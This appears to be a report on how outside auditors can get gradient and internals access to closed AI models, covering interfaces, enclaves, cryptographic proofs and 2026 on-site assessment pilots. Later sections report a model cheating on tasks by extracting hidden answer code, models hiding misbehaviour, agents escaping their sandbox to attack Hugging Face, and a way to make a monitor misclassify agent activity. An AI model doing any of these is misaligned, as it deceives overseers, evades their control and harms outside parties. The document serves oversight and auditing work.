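Suppose the target is 1.2 on the "skip" prompt and −0.3 on the "read" prompt, and one head gets a total score of −0.6. This score estimates that copying the head's output from the "read" run would lower the target from 1.2 to 0.6. In the second request, the auditor asks the server to make the real patch for each of the 20 highest-scoring heads, which takes 20 forward passes. If the head's real effect is −0.4, the head matters, but the estimate was 50% too large. The scores for all the heads needn't add up to the full difference of −1.5, because an early head's effect partly passes through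 later ones.

Every token before "read" or "skip" should score zero, which gives the auditor a check that needs no extra work. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations are the same in both runs until the word that differs. If some of these earlier tokens have nonzero scores, the server may have misaligned the prompts, or its arithmetic may vary from run to run. Sending the same prompt twice would distinguish these, since any remaining nonzero scores would come from run-to-run variation.

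#### What the developer has to check

The developer's software can make most of the checks automatically. It should confirm that the requested places and target are on the agreed list, and that the request returns sums over whole heads. If the auditor could choose groups of one number, the request would return individual products of activations and gradients. The software should also count the returned values against the limit for the whole audit. It has to estimate the memory a job needs before accepting it, and clear that memory before the next user's job begins.

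Even harmless results can reveal details of the model's architecture. A list of 5,120 scores, labelled by layer and head, shows that the model has 80 layers of 64 heads. A developer who wants to hide this could return scores for groups of heads under made-up names, and reveal which heads are in a group only when the auditor needs to examine that group more closely.

### A fixed menu or the auditor's own code

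The developer could offer this job as a predefined operation, with the auditor filling in the prompts, the target and the places to examine. Engineers then have to review the operation only once. Tinker's built-in losses are an example. According to Thinking Machines, the losses for reinforcement learning accept exactly three inputs, and the server rejects a request that includes any others. But an auditor who thinks of a new test has to wait for someone to build it.

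At the other extreme, the auditor could run any program next to the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe an internal Anthropic system like this, called Garçon, which lets researchers attach arbitrary code to models on a remote cluster. Users can't safely share a copy of a model because one user's code could interfere with another's. Each user therefore needs a separate copy, which gets expensive with large models.

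An outside auditor's program could also read the weights and hide them in its results. If it stored two bits of stolen data in the last digits of each of the 5.12 million scores, each job would leak 1.28 megabytes. Even if the thief first compressed the model to 125 gigabytes, copying it would take about 98,000 jobs. A limit on results is therefore a serious obstacle to theft, even by malicious code, as long as the machine has no other connection to the outside. It wouldn't protect a small secret, such as a description of the architecture, which would fit in a single job's results.

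Tinker's custom losses avoid the problem by running the customer's function on the customer's computer. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* points out that this keeps arbitrary code off the machine that holds the weights, which makes security much easier. The method needs an extra forward pass, which raises the computation by half, and a step can take up to three times as long. Tinker can now also run some custom losses entirely on the server, which avoids the extra pass. Running the loss on the customer's computer works because a loss needs only the model's outputs. Running a function of the activations this way would mean sending them to the auditor.

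An intervention graph is a compromise between flexibility for the auditor and control for the developer. NNsight supports 217 basic operations, enough for nearly any experiment, and the server receives a list of steps that it can inspect before running anything. Approving each operation separately isn't enough, because harmless operations can combine into a harmful request. For example, a graph can read a weight matrix and save it in only two steps. The developer therefore also needs rules about what a graph may read and return. The graph is also a precise record of the test, so another auditor could rerun it on the next version of the model.

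| Design | What the auditor can do | What the developer has to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | Change the prompts and settings of approved tests | Each operation, once |
| Split computation, as in Tinker | Use any loss based on log-probabilities | The values that cross the network |
| Intervention graph, as in NNsight | Combine approved operations freely, including changes to the backward pass | Every graph and its results |
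| Arbitrary code, as in Garçon | Anything | A sealed machine for each auditor, and all results |

Bucknall and Trager mention another approach, proposed by the organisation OpenMined, in which the auditor writes code against a mock version of the system and the code then runs remotely on the real one. If the developer's staff review each version before it runs, this allows almost any test, but slowly. An auditor who revises an experiment ten times, with a day's review each time, spends two working weeks waiting. The approach suits a few unusual tests, alongside a menu or graphs for everything else.

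### Technical faults that can distort the results

A remote interface can return wrong gradients without an error message. An auditor who receives plausible scores has no reason to suspect the software, so it's worth testing the interface before using it.

#### Serving software without a backward pass

Software that answers customers' prompts runs only forward passes and doesn't save the intermediate results that a backward pass needs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that popular serving systems such as vLLM and TensorRT-LLM don't let users inspect or modify the model. A developer would probably run gradient requests on its training software instead.

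A backward pass that works except at one step can mislead an auditor, whereas a request that fails outright does no harm. Rounding can cause this problem. A rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its gradient there is zero, and unless the software makes an exception for it, no gradient passes back through that step. The auditor would see scores of zero for whole layers and might conclude that those layers played no part in the answer.

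To test for this, the auditor adds a small amount to an activation whose reported gradient is zero. If adding 0.1 raises the target by 0.03, the gradient should have been about 0.3, and the backward pass is broken. A full patch is a less reliable test, because even a correct gradient can miss a large effect. An auditor without write access can ask the developer to run the test on components the auditor picks.

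#### Models split across many chips

A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, so running it takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Each chip holds a slice of every large matrix and computes part of the result. When a graph uses an activation, NDIF collects its pieces from all the chips, runs the auditor's operations on the full activation, and splits it up again.

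Mistakes in this step can change the size of the gradients. If eight chips each hold the same complete gradient and the software wrongly adds them together, every score comes out eight times too large. The ranking is still correct, so the error only shows up when the auditor compares a score with the measured effect of a real patch or a small nudge. Returning one chip's share as if it were the whole gradient is worse because it affects some components more than others, which changes the order of the ranking.

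Comparing about 20 gradients, spread across layers and heads, with the measured effects of small nudges should expose either fault. The developer can also run a smaller model from the same family on one chip and then across eight. The two sets of scores should agree except for rounding.

#### Differences between the training and serving copies

Gradients computed with the training software are for a slightly different model from the one customers use. The serving copy may store its weights less precisely or add numbers in a different order. The effect is usually tiny, but it can be larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many feedforward blocks. When two blocks have nearly equal routing scores, a rounding difference can change which one receives the token, and the activations then change abruptly.

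The auditor can measure the gap by having both copies score the same replies. Tinker already provides both sets of log-probabilities, since its reinforcement-learning losses take the ones recorded during sampling, and the training call returns its own. Small differences matter most in estimates of rare events. If the copies' log-probabilities differ by 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, the difference over a 500-token reply is 5, which changes the reply's probability by a factor of about 150. If the differences are random, they mostly cancel out, and the factor is typically about 1.25.

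The weights may also change during an audit. For sampling, Tinker offers a "snapshot" with fixed weights and an "inflight" version that can switch to newer weights while the customer is using it. An auditor should ask for a snapshot and score the same few hundred replies at the beginning and end of the audit to check that the weights have not changed.

#### Memory for long prompts

An agent's transcript can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and a backward pass needs stored intermediate values for all of them. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, storing one activation vector per layer takes 1.3 megabytes per token, or 131 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens and 1.3 terabytes for the million tokens that some models accept. A full backward pass uses several times as many values. Software can save memory by storing only one vector per layer and recalculating the other values when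 it needs them, which takes about as much computation as one more forward pass.

A server that runs short of memory might reject the request, or it might cut the prompt or stop the backward pass partway through the text without reporting it. If it did either of these without reporting it, all the early tokens would score exactly zero in an input attribution, and the auditor might conclude that the model had ignored its original instructions.

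To check whether gradients reach the whole prompt, the auditor can put a fact that the answer depends on near the start of a long prompt, such as a code word the model must repeat at the end. If the model repeats the code word correctly but the tokens that contain it score exactly zero, the gradient never reached them. The auditor should then move the fact later in the prompt until its tokens get nonzero scores, and treat everything before that point as untested.

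#### Checking the interface on a public model

A developer can make all this testing easier by putting an open-weight model behind the same interface. Auditors then send it the requests they plan to send to the closed model, run the same requests on their own copy of the open-weight model, and compare the results number by number. This would catch most programming mistakes, including ones nobody thought to look for. It can't reveal faults that appear only at the closed model's size. It also assumes the developer is honest, since the comparison doesn't prove which model or program handles the auditors' requests to the closed model.

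## Using secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A developer that runs the audit interface on its own servers can read every prompt the auditor sends. It could also answer from a different model without the auditor noticing. Secure enclaves address both problems. Cryptographic proofs can show which model answered, but the developer still has to see the prompt to produce the proof. Encrypted computation hides the prompt, but so far it is too slow for large models.

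### How an enclave shows what it is running

A secure enclave is hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and can prove which program ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) traces this ability to secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, so anyone who copies that memory gets only scrambled data.

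The proof is called attestation. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of each layer, from the firmware up to the application. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the program changes. The chip signs these hashes together with a random number from the auditor and a public key that the enclave has just generated. The random number shows that the report is fresh, and the key lets the auditor encrypt data for this enclave alone. The auditor then builds the same software from its public source code and compares the hashes. If nobody outside can reproduce the build, the auditor learns that some fixed program is running but not which one.

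An audit in an enclave would go like this:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a program, including which results it may release and to whom.
2. One of them starts the enclave, and both check its attestation.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted tests. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the program and releases the agreed results.
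5. The enclave shuts down and destroys its temporary key.

For the attribution-patching job described earlier, the agreed result would be one score per attention head and token. The enclave doesn't make that result safer to release, since a gradient reveals as much about the weights as it would coming from an ordinary server. It also stops the developer from searching the requests for signs of an attack, because the developer can't see them. The auditor and the developer therefore have to write the limits on queries and exported data into the program, where both can check them before loading anything.

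### The OpenMined pilots

In 2024, OpenMined tested the procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the test, which used the public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's secret weights and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Writing and approving the computation took most of the rest, so an auditor who revised an experiment ten times could spend over four hours on those two steps.

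The first test with real secrets took place in 2026 on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. In the AVERI test, the organisation's staff decrypted and graded the replies.

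The method depends on both sides approving the code, but Google's code for running Gemini was also secret. OpenMined's software partly solves this problem. It lets the developer black out parts of the code if the enclave confirms that those parts call only functions from an agreed list, such as those that add or multiply arrays, and none that can send data out. Rewriting Gemini's code to meet this rule was too much work for the pilot, so some of it went uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted.

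Trask and colleagues acknowledge two other gaps in the 2026 pilot. Outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test. The pilot is good evidence that an enclave can keep test questions from leaking into training data by accident, but weaker evidence that it can stop a developer determined to cheat. Using an independent cloud provider would strengthen that evidence.

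Both pilots involved sending prompts and collecting replies, and neither gave the evaluators activations or gradients. The 2024 team suggested adding NNsight so that an auditor could propose a computation without learning the model's architecture.

### Connecting the audited model to the deployed one

The hash of the weights shows that the enclave loaded a particular file, but not that customers use the same one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a protocol that covers this too. After an audit, the enclave publishes a signed record that connects the hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data to the result. The developer then also serves customers from an enclave that won't start unless the hash of its model matches the record. This enclave attaches a signed statement to each reply, so a customer can check that the reply came from the audited model.

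The protocol also covers cases where a developer compresses a model before the audit. An enclave compresses the model and signs a record linking the compressed version to the original. This proves that it came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the audit step on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, using an Amazon enclave that had no GPU. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Almost all of the slowdown came from the missing GPU, since an unprotected machine with the same number of processor cores produced only 2.04 tokens a second.

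### Enclaves on GPUs in 2026

GPU enclaves are now in commercial use. Google Cloud, for instance, uses confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips to host Apple's private AI service. Measurements of the slowdown vary a lot:

| Workload | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Two models on one H100 | 17.7% and 21.1% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* |
| Text generation on one to eight B200s, well configured | About 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
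| Text generation on one B200 with standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Long prompt, short reply, on eight B200s | Up to about 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200s, 16-bit | 11–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200s, 8-bit | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |

The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each workload on the same machine with the protection on and off, and found that the arithmetic barely slows down. The slowdown comes from encrypting commands to the chips and traffic between them. Better software removes most of the slowdown from encrypting commands.

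Auditors should expect more than the 1–3%. That figure applies to long replies, where the model spends most of its time generating text token by token. Scoring a supplied reply or reading activations from a transcript means processing a lot of text at once and generating little or nothing, which is closer to the 14% case.

#### Backward passes and models on many chips

The training runs show that the hardware can compute the gradients an auditor needs. Asad and Grunseid trained a model with 41 billion weights and another with about 43 billion, each split across eight chips with encrypted links. Training consists largely of backward passes, which compute activation gradients on the way to the weight gradients. But the runs were ordinary training jobs on the company's own models. None of these tests has yet combined a closed model, an outside auditor's gradient request and a GPU enclave.

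Model size is a harder limit. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight would fit, with about 460 gigabytes left for activations and their gradients, but there would not be room for a full weight gradient as well. At two bytes per weight, the model itself would not fit. Asad and Grunseid served a model with 397 billion weights this way.

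Larger models need several machines, but turning on the protection blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network. Data has to pass through the main processors and the slow encrypted channels between them and the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown. The 2026 OpenMined team lists clusters of many machines as future work, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips might reveal details of a model.

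### What a cryptographic proof establishes

A proof of inference needs no trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that fixes them without listing them. For each reply, it then proves a statement of the form

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

Here *F* is the model's exact calculation, *W* is the committed weights, *x* is the prompt, *r* is the random seed used to pick tokens, and *y* is the reply. The auditor can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, checking it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the reply reveals.

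Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This took more than 40 times as long as the model's own calculation and cost about 6 cents. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, takes 388 seconds to prove a single inference by a 7-billion-weight model. Each Sable proof leaks a little about the weights because it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model, and an automated audit could easily need that many.

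The largest model in this group, Llama 4 Maverick, has about 400 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve proves the model's calculation while hiding the weights. On one H100, it handles about 111 tokens a second in batches, or roughly nine seconds per 1,024-token passage. By default, each proof confirms only the token that follows the passage. A commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit but stores about 32 bytes of encoded data per weight, or 32 terabytes for a trillion-weight model.

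These proofs apply to a slightly different model from the one customers normally use. Proof systems work with integers, so both Sable and FlashProve replace the model's decimal arithmetic with integer arithmetic. The most likely token differed between Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original at about 14% of positions. The difference matters less if the developer also serves the integer version to customers.

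#### Proving a gradient

Proofs can already cover the gradients computed during fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA* (2025) explains that the gradient computation makes training harder to verify than inference. It offers zero-knowledge proofs that a developer computed the weight updates correctly when fine-tuning a large language model with LoRA, the method that Tinker uses. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) offers proofs that a developer followed agreed training rules, while hiding the data and the gradients. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that a developer ran the requested fine-tuning. But neither system gives the auditor the gradient of a chosen output for tracing what caused it.

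In principle, a developer could prove that kind of gradient too, since a backward pass consists mostly of the same multiplications and additions as a forward pass. If each operation took the same time to prove, proving both passes might take about three times as long as proving the forward pass alone. The integer arithmetic is a harder problem because its rounding steps block the gradient. The developer and auditor would have to agree on a separate integer formula for the backward pass, and the proof would show only that the developer followed it.

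### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, the auditor encrypts a 5, the developer's server multiplies it by a weight of 3, and the auditor decrypts the result to get 15. The developer never sees the 5. The auditor never receives the 3, but can easily work it out in an example this simple. This method would hide the auditor's tests from the developer without special hardware, but it would not prove which weights the server used.

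Secure multi-party computation splits each secret into random-looking shares. A prompt value of 7 might become 12 for one party and −5 for the other. To add two secrets, each party adds its own shares. Multiplying them requires the parties to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications per token. Shortcuts can expose the weights, as Li, Wang and colleagues showed by breaking one encrypted-inference design.

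### Tlaie and Farrell's proposal

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) combines these tools into a plan for remote audits that use a model's internals, including its gradients. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer auditors to work on site, but think that political and legal obstacles currently make this difficult across borders. They sort the threats to a remote audit by how capable the attacker must be and how deliberate the act is, from someone accidentally posting a password online to a government's hackers stealing the weights.

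Their safeguards have five parts:

| Aim | Main tools |
|---|---|
| Keep weights and tests private | Enclaves, encrypted computation, restricted interfaces |
| Stop the results from revealing secrets | Added noise (differential privacy), sealed test environments, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Confirm that the right model entered the audit | Hashes, digital signatures, blockchain records |
| Confirm that the results are genuine | Zero-knowledge proofs, blockchain records |
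| Control who does what | Assigned roles, isolated networks, bandwidth limits, permanent logs |

Tlaie and Farrell consider enclaves the most promising way to keep inputs private and think homomorphic encryption is far from ready for modern language models. In 2025 they didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights, a question the Blackwell results have since answered.

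Some of the other tools are poorly suited to gradient audits. Differential privacy adds noise to hide the influence of individual training examples. It doesn't hide the weights, and the noise can obscure the small effects an auditor is looking for. A blockchain can show that nobody altered a record after it was written, but not that the record was true. Two parties who each keep a copy of a signed log would get much the same benefit with less trouble. Tlaie and Farrell proposed the combined system but did not build or test it.

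### What neither attestation nor proofs can guarantee

#### The deployed model

An auditor can confirm that every test ran on the file with a particular hash, or on weights with a particular commitment. If the auditor has also checked the program, this rules out the kind of swapped response that Goyal and colleagues simulated. But it doesn't establish which model the file contains. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the person checking a proof compares the commitment with the "announced model identity", which normally comes from the developer.

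Attestable Audits closes this gap only if the developer serves customers from enclaves and customers check the signatures. The product may also include system prompts, filters and tools that the hash of the weights doesn't cover. Any update to the weights changes the hash, even if it doesn't change behaviour, so an auditor who finds a mismatch can't tell from it whether the old results still apply.

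Without such a system, the auditor can still make a rough check by sending a few hundred non-secret prompts to both the enclave and the public product, then comparing the log-probabilities, or the replies if the product doesn't provide them. This would expose a crude substitution, but it could miss a developer that uses a different model only for certain users or topics. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, the highest of which lets the auditor rule out significant deception by the developer. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible.

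#### The approved code

Attestation shows which program ran, but that program may still leak data. The agreed list of functions in OpenMined's software stops hidden code from opening a network connection, but it wouldn't stop an auditor's code from hiding pieces of the weights in the scores it is allowed to release. Ordinary mistakes are probably a more common danger. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 issues in the GPU enclave system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages privately, including eight that could have let attackers bypass its privacy guarantees. Meta made these mistakes despite its resources, so an audit enclave needs its own security review before anyone loads frontier weights into it.

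#### The hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclave hardware. Some attacks infer secrets from timing or other side effects of a computation. Others disturb the chip to cause errors, or make it treat two memory addresses as the same location. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key could forge attestations for a program that never ran. Manufacturers fix many of these flaws, and because the attestation includes the firmware version, an auditor can refuse to use a machine that lacks the latest fixes. This doesn't protect against unpublished flaws. Asad and Grunseid reported encouraging slowdown figures but did not test security.

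Schnabl and colleagues point out a trade-off in repeating an audit on several manufacturers' enclaves. An attacker would have to break every type of enclave to fake the result, but breaking any one type is enough to steal the weights or the tests. An auditor could run the secret tests on one type of enclave and repeat only non-secret tests on the others.

### Comparing the tools

Getting enclaves to support gradient audits now looks more like an engineering project than a research problem. A sensible next pilot would run the attribution-patching job on a large open-weight model across eight confidential GPUs and compare every score with those from an unprotected copy. The cryptographic tools need much more work before they could support the same job.

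| Tool | What it hides, and from whom | Shows which weights ran? | Cost | Ready for frontier-scale gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU enclave | Weights from the auditor, tests from the developer, both from the machine's owner | Yes, if the hardware and code are sound | About 1–3% for well-configured text generation, 11–24% for training | Nearly, for models that fit on one machine; not shown across several |
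| Proof without zero knowledge (Sable) | Little; weights leak over many proofs, and the developer sees the tests | Yes | Over 40 times the original calculation | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | Weights from the auditor; the developer sees the tests | Yes | About nine seconds per 1,024-token passage on a 400-billion-weight model | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | Tests from the developer; weights stay on its server | No | Too high for modern language models | No |
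| Secure multi-party computation | Each party's secrets from the others | Not by itself | Heavy network traffic for every multiplication | No |

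## Working on site, and what auditors have been given so far

Enclaves and cryptographic proofs are mainly useful when auditors work remotely. If auditors work at the developer's offices, on its machines, gradient methods require little new technology. The developer's researchers already run backward passes there, because training requires them. The researchers may also have tools that an outsider couldn't build in time, such as the transcoders and verbalizers that Anthropic has trained for its own models.

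### Why gradient work is easier on site

The attribution-patching job described earlier produces about 3.9 gigabytes of activations and gradients, but the auditors may need only 5,120 scores. A remote interface has to keep everything else from leaving the server, so the developer limits in advance what the auditors can calculate. On site, the auditors can look through all 3.9 gigabytes, modify the backward pass, or follow up a strange score with a method nobody had planned for. The developer only has to check what they take away, and 5,120 scores are few enough for a person to check by hand.

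This also saves time, because the auditor doesn't have to wait for the developer to review every version of an experiment. On a machine with no outside connection, an auditor could run ten versions in a day and submit only the final results.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, argues for on-site work on security grounds. It defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Remote evaluators often need credentials that travel over the internet, and an attacker who breaks into their network could steal them. The damage could be especially serious if those credentials open an interface to the model's internals. On site, the developer can insist on its own devices, locked rooms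 and escorts. Patent lawyers follow a similar practice when they read source code. They use the other side's secured computers, which log every inspection, and take no copies away.

On-site work protects the developer's weights better than the auditor's tests, because the developer's machines process every prompt. It also doesn't prove which model those machines have loaded, unless the auditors use an enclave as well. Auditors who work on site aren't automatically allowed to run a backward pass. Their access to the model in 2026 has ranged from none to studying its internals.

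### What auditors have received through interfaces

Before the on-site work began, auditors mostly received model outputs. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early versions of models and, when a test required it, versions with fewer safeguards. Several organisations also got the raw chain of thought.

One project in that account involved weight gradients indirectly. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It showed outsiders the methods and results over several weeks rather than asking them to repeat the expensive training. It changed the procedure in response to their comments and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. A developer could use the same arrangement for gradient methods on a closed model, though the reviewers would be judging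 evidence the developer had produced.

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, has had fuller access to outputs than most auditors. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The developers approved which non-public details METR could disclose.

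#### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version with fewer restrictions, and the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about its safety claims.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

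| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Activations might have helped it detect more of the cheating, but even with full access to the model's internals, METR would still have had to decide how to count it.

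The limits on access mattered more for alignment. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved and hid it. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught them, since its monitoring might also catch worse behaviour. But if a later model misbehaved less, METR would need to establish whether it had improved or had learned to evade the monitors. METR considers this impossible in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because it requires "deep access to internal systems".

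OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The first on-site investigations

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. For example, changing one software setting made a system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's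 infrastructure. Gradients would not have helped find it, because the fault lay in the software around the model.

The next investigation followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their restricted environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on site at OpenAI for six days in July and August.

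The investigators could read transcripts, question staff and ask for more records. But they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues point out. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Without access to the model, the investigators couldn't test explanations for what they read. Suppose a transcript shows an agent joining the attack just after another agent posts a message. An investigator who can run the model could delete the message, resume the run from that point 100 times and count how often the agent still joins. With activations and write access, the investigator could then look for the part of the model that responded to the message. With transcripts alone, the investigator can conclude only that the message is a plausible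 cause. Query access would have helped more here than gradients, and OpenAI could have provided it on the same premises.

### The September pledges

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The heads of the largest AI companies had already publicly accepted the idea of embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that his company was "unilaterally committing" to them. Charnock and colleagues describe this commitment as an ongoing arrangement. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

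Over 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees. This covers the systems, data and tools that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, as well as private conversations with relevant employees. If a company's own safety researchers compute gradients for such an assessment, embedded evaluators would get access to gradients too.

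They also want evaluators to keep editorial control, describe their access publicly and face only temporary redactions for purposes such as security and privacy. OpenAI set out its own principles for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles include time to fix problems before findings are published.

### OpenAI's pilot with four organisations

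On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms below come from that announcement and from the assessors' own statements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Length and scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, testing four claims about scheming in two stages | At first, selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, staff, tools and compute | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
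| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers helping to monitor, debug and align training runs | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a later test of monitoring, agreed in outline | Replies from the run's checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | OpenAI's general protocol for publication and disclosure periods |
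| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report under Transluce's editorial control; redactions possible, and no results on internal-only models |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and "access to checkpoints" can mean different things. METR's terms mention sampling, which means sending prompts and collecting replies. Apollo's terms mention checkpoints together with tools and compute for independent testing, which might allow backward passes or only more prompts. An auditor signing such an agreement should make sure it states which operations are allowed on each checkpoint.

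Goodfire is the only assessor whose work centres on model internals, so it has the most obvious use for gradients, although OpenAI's description doesn't mention them. It is also the least like an outside auditor, because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well be valuable, but nobody has asked Goodfire for an independent verdict on the finished model. If Goodfire finds a circuit for deception and OpenAI trains it away, the public may learn only what Goodfire later publishes.

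*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for compute, equipment and workspace. The two organisations intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027.

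Apollo also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

#### Objections to the pilot

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argues in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

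OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

These objections concern people and records more than model internals, which is the right emphasis for Apollo's claims. An auditor can't use gradients to determine whether a model attempted sabotage in a session whose logs the auditor never saw, but an employee may know which logs to ask for.

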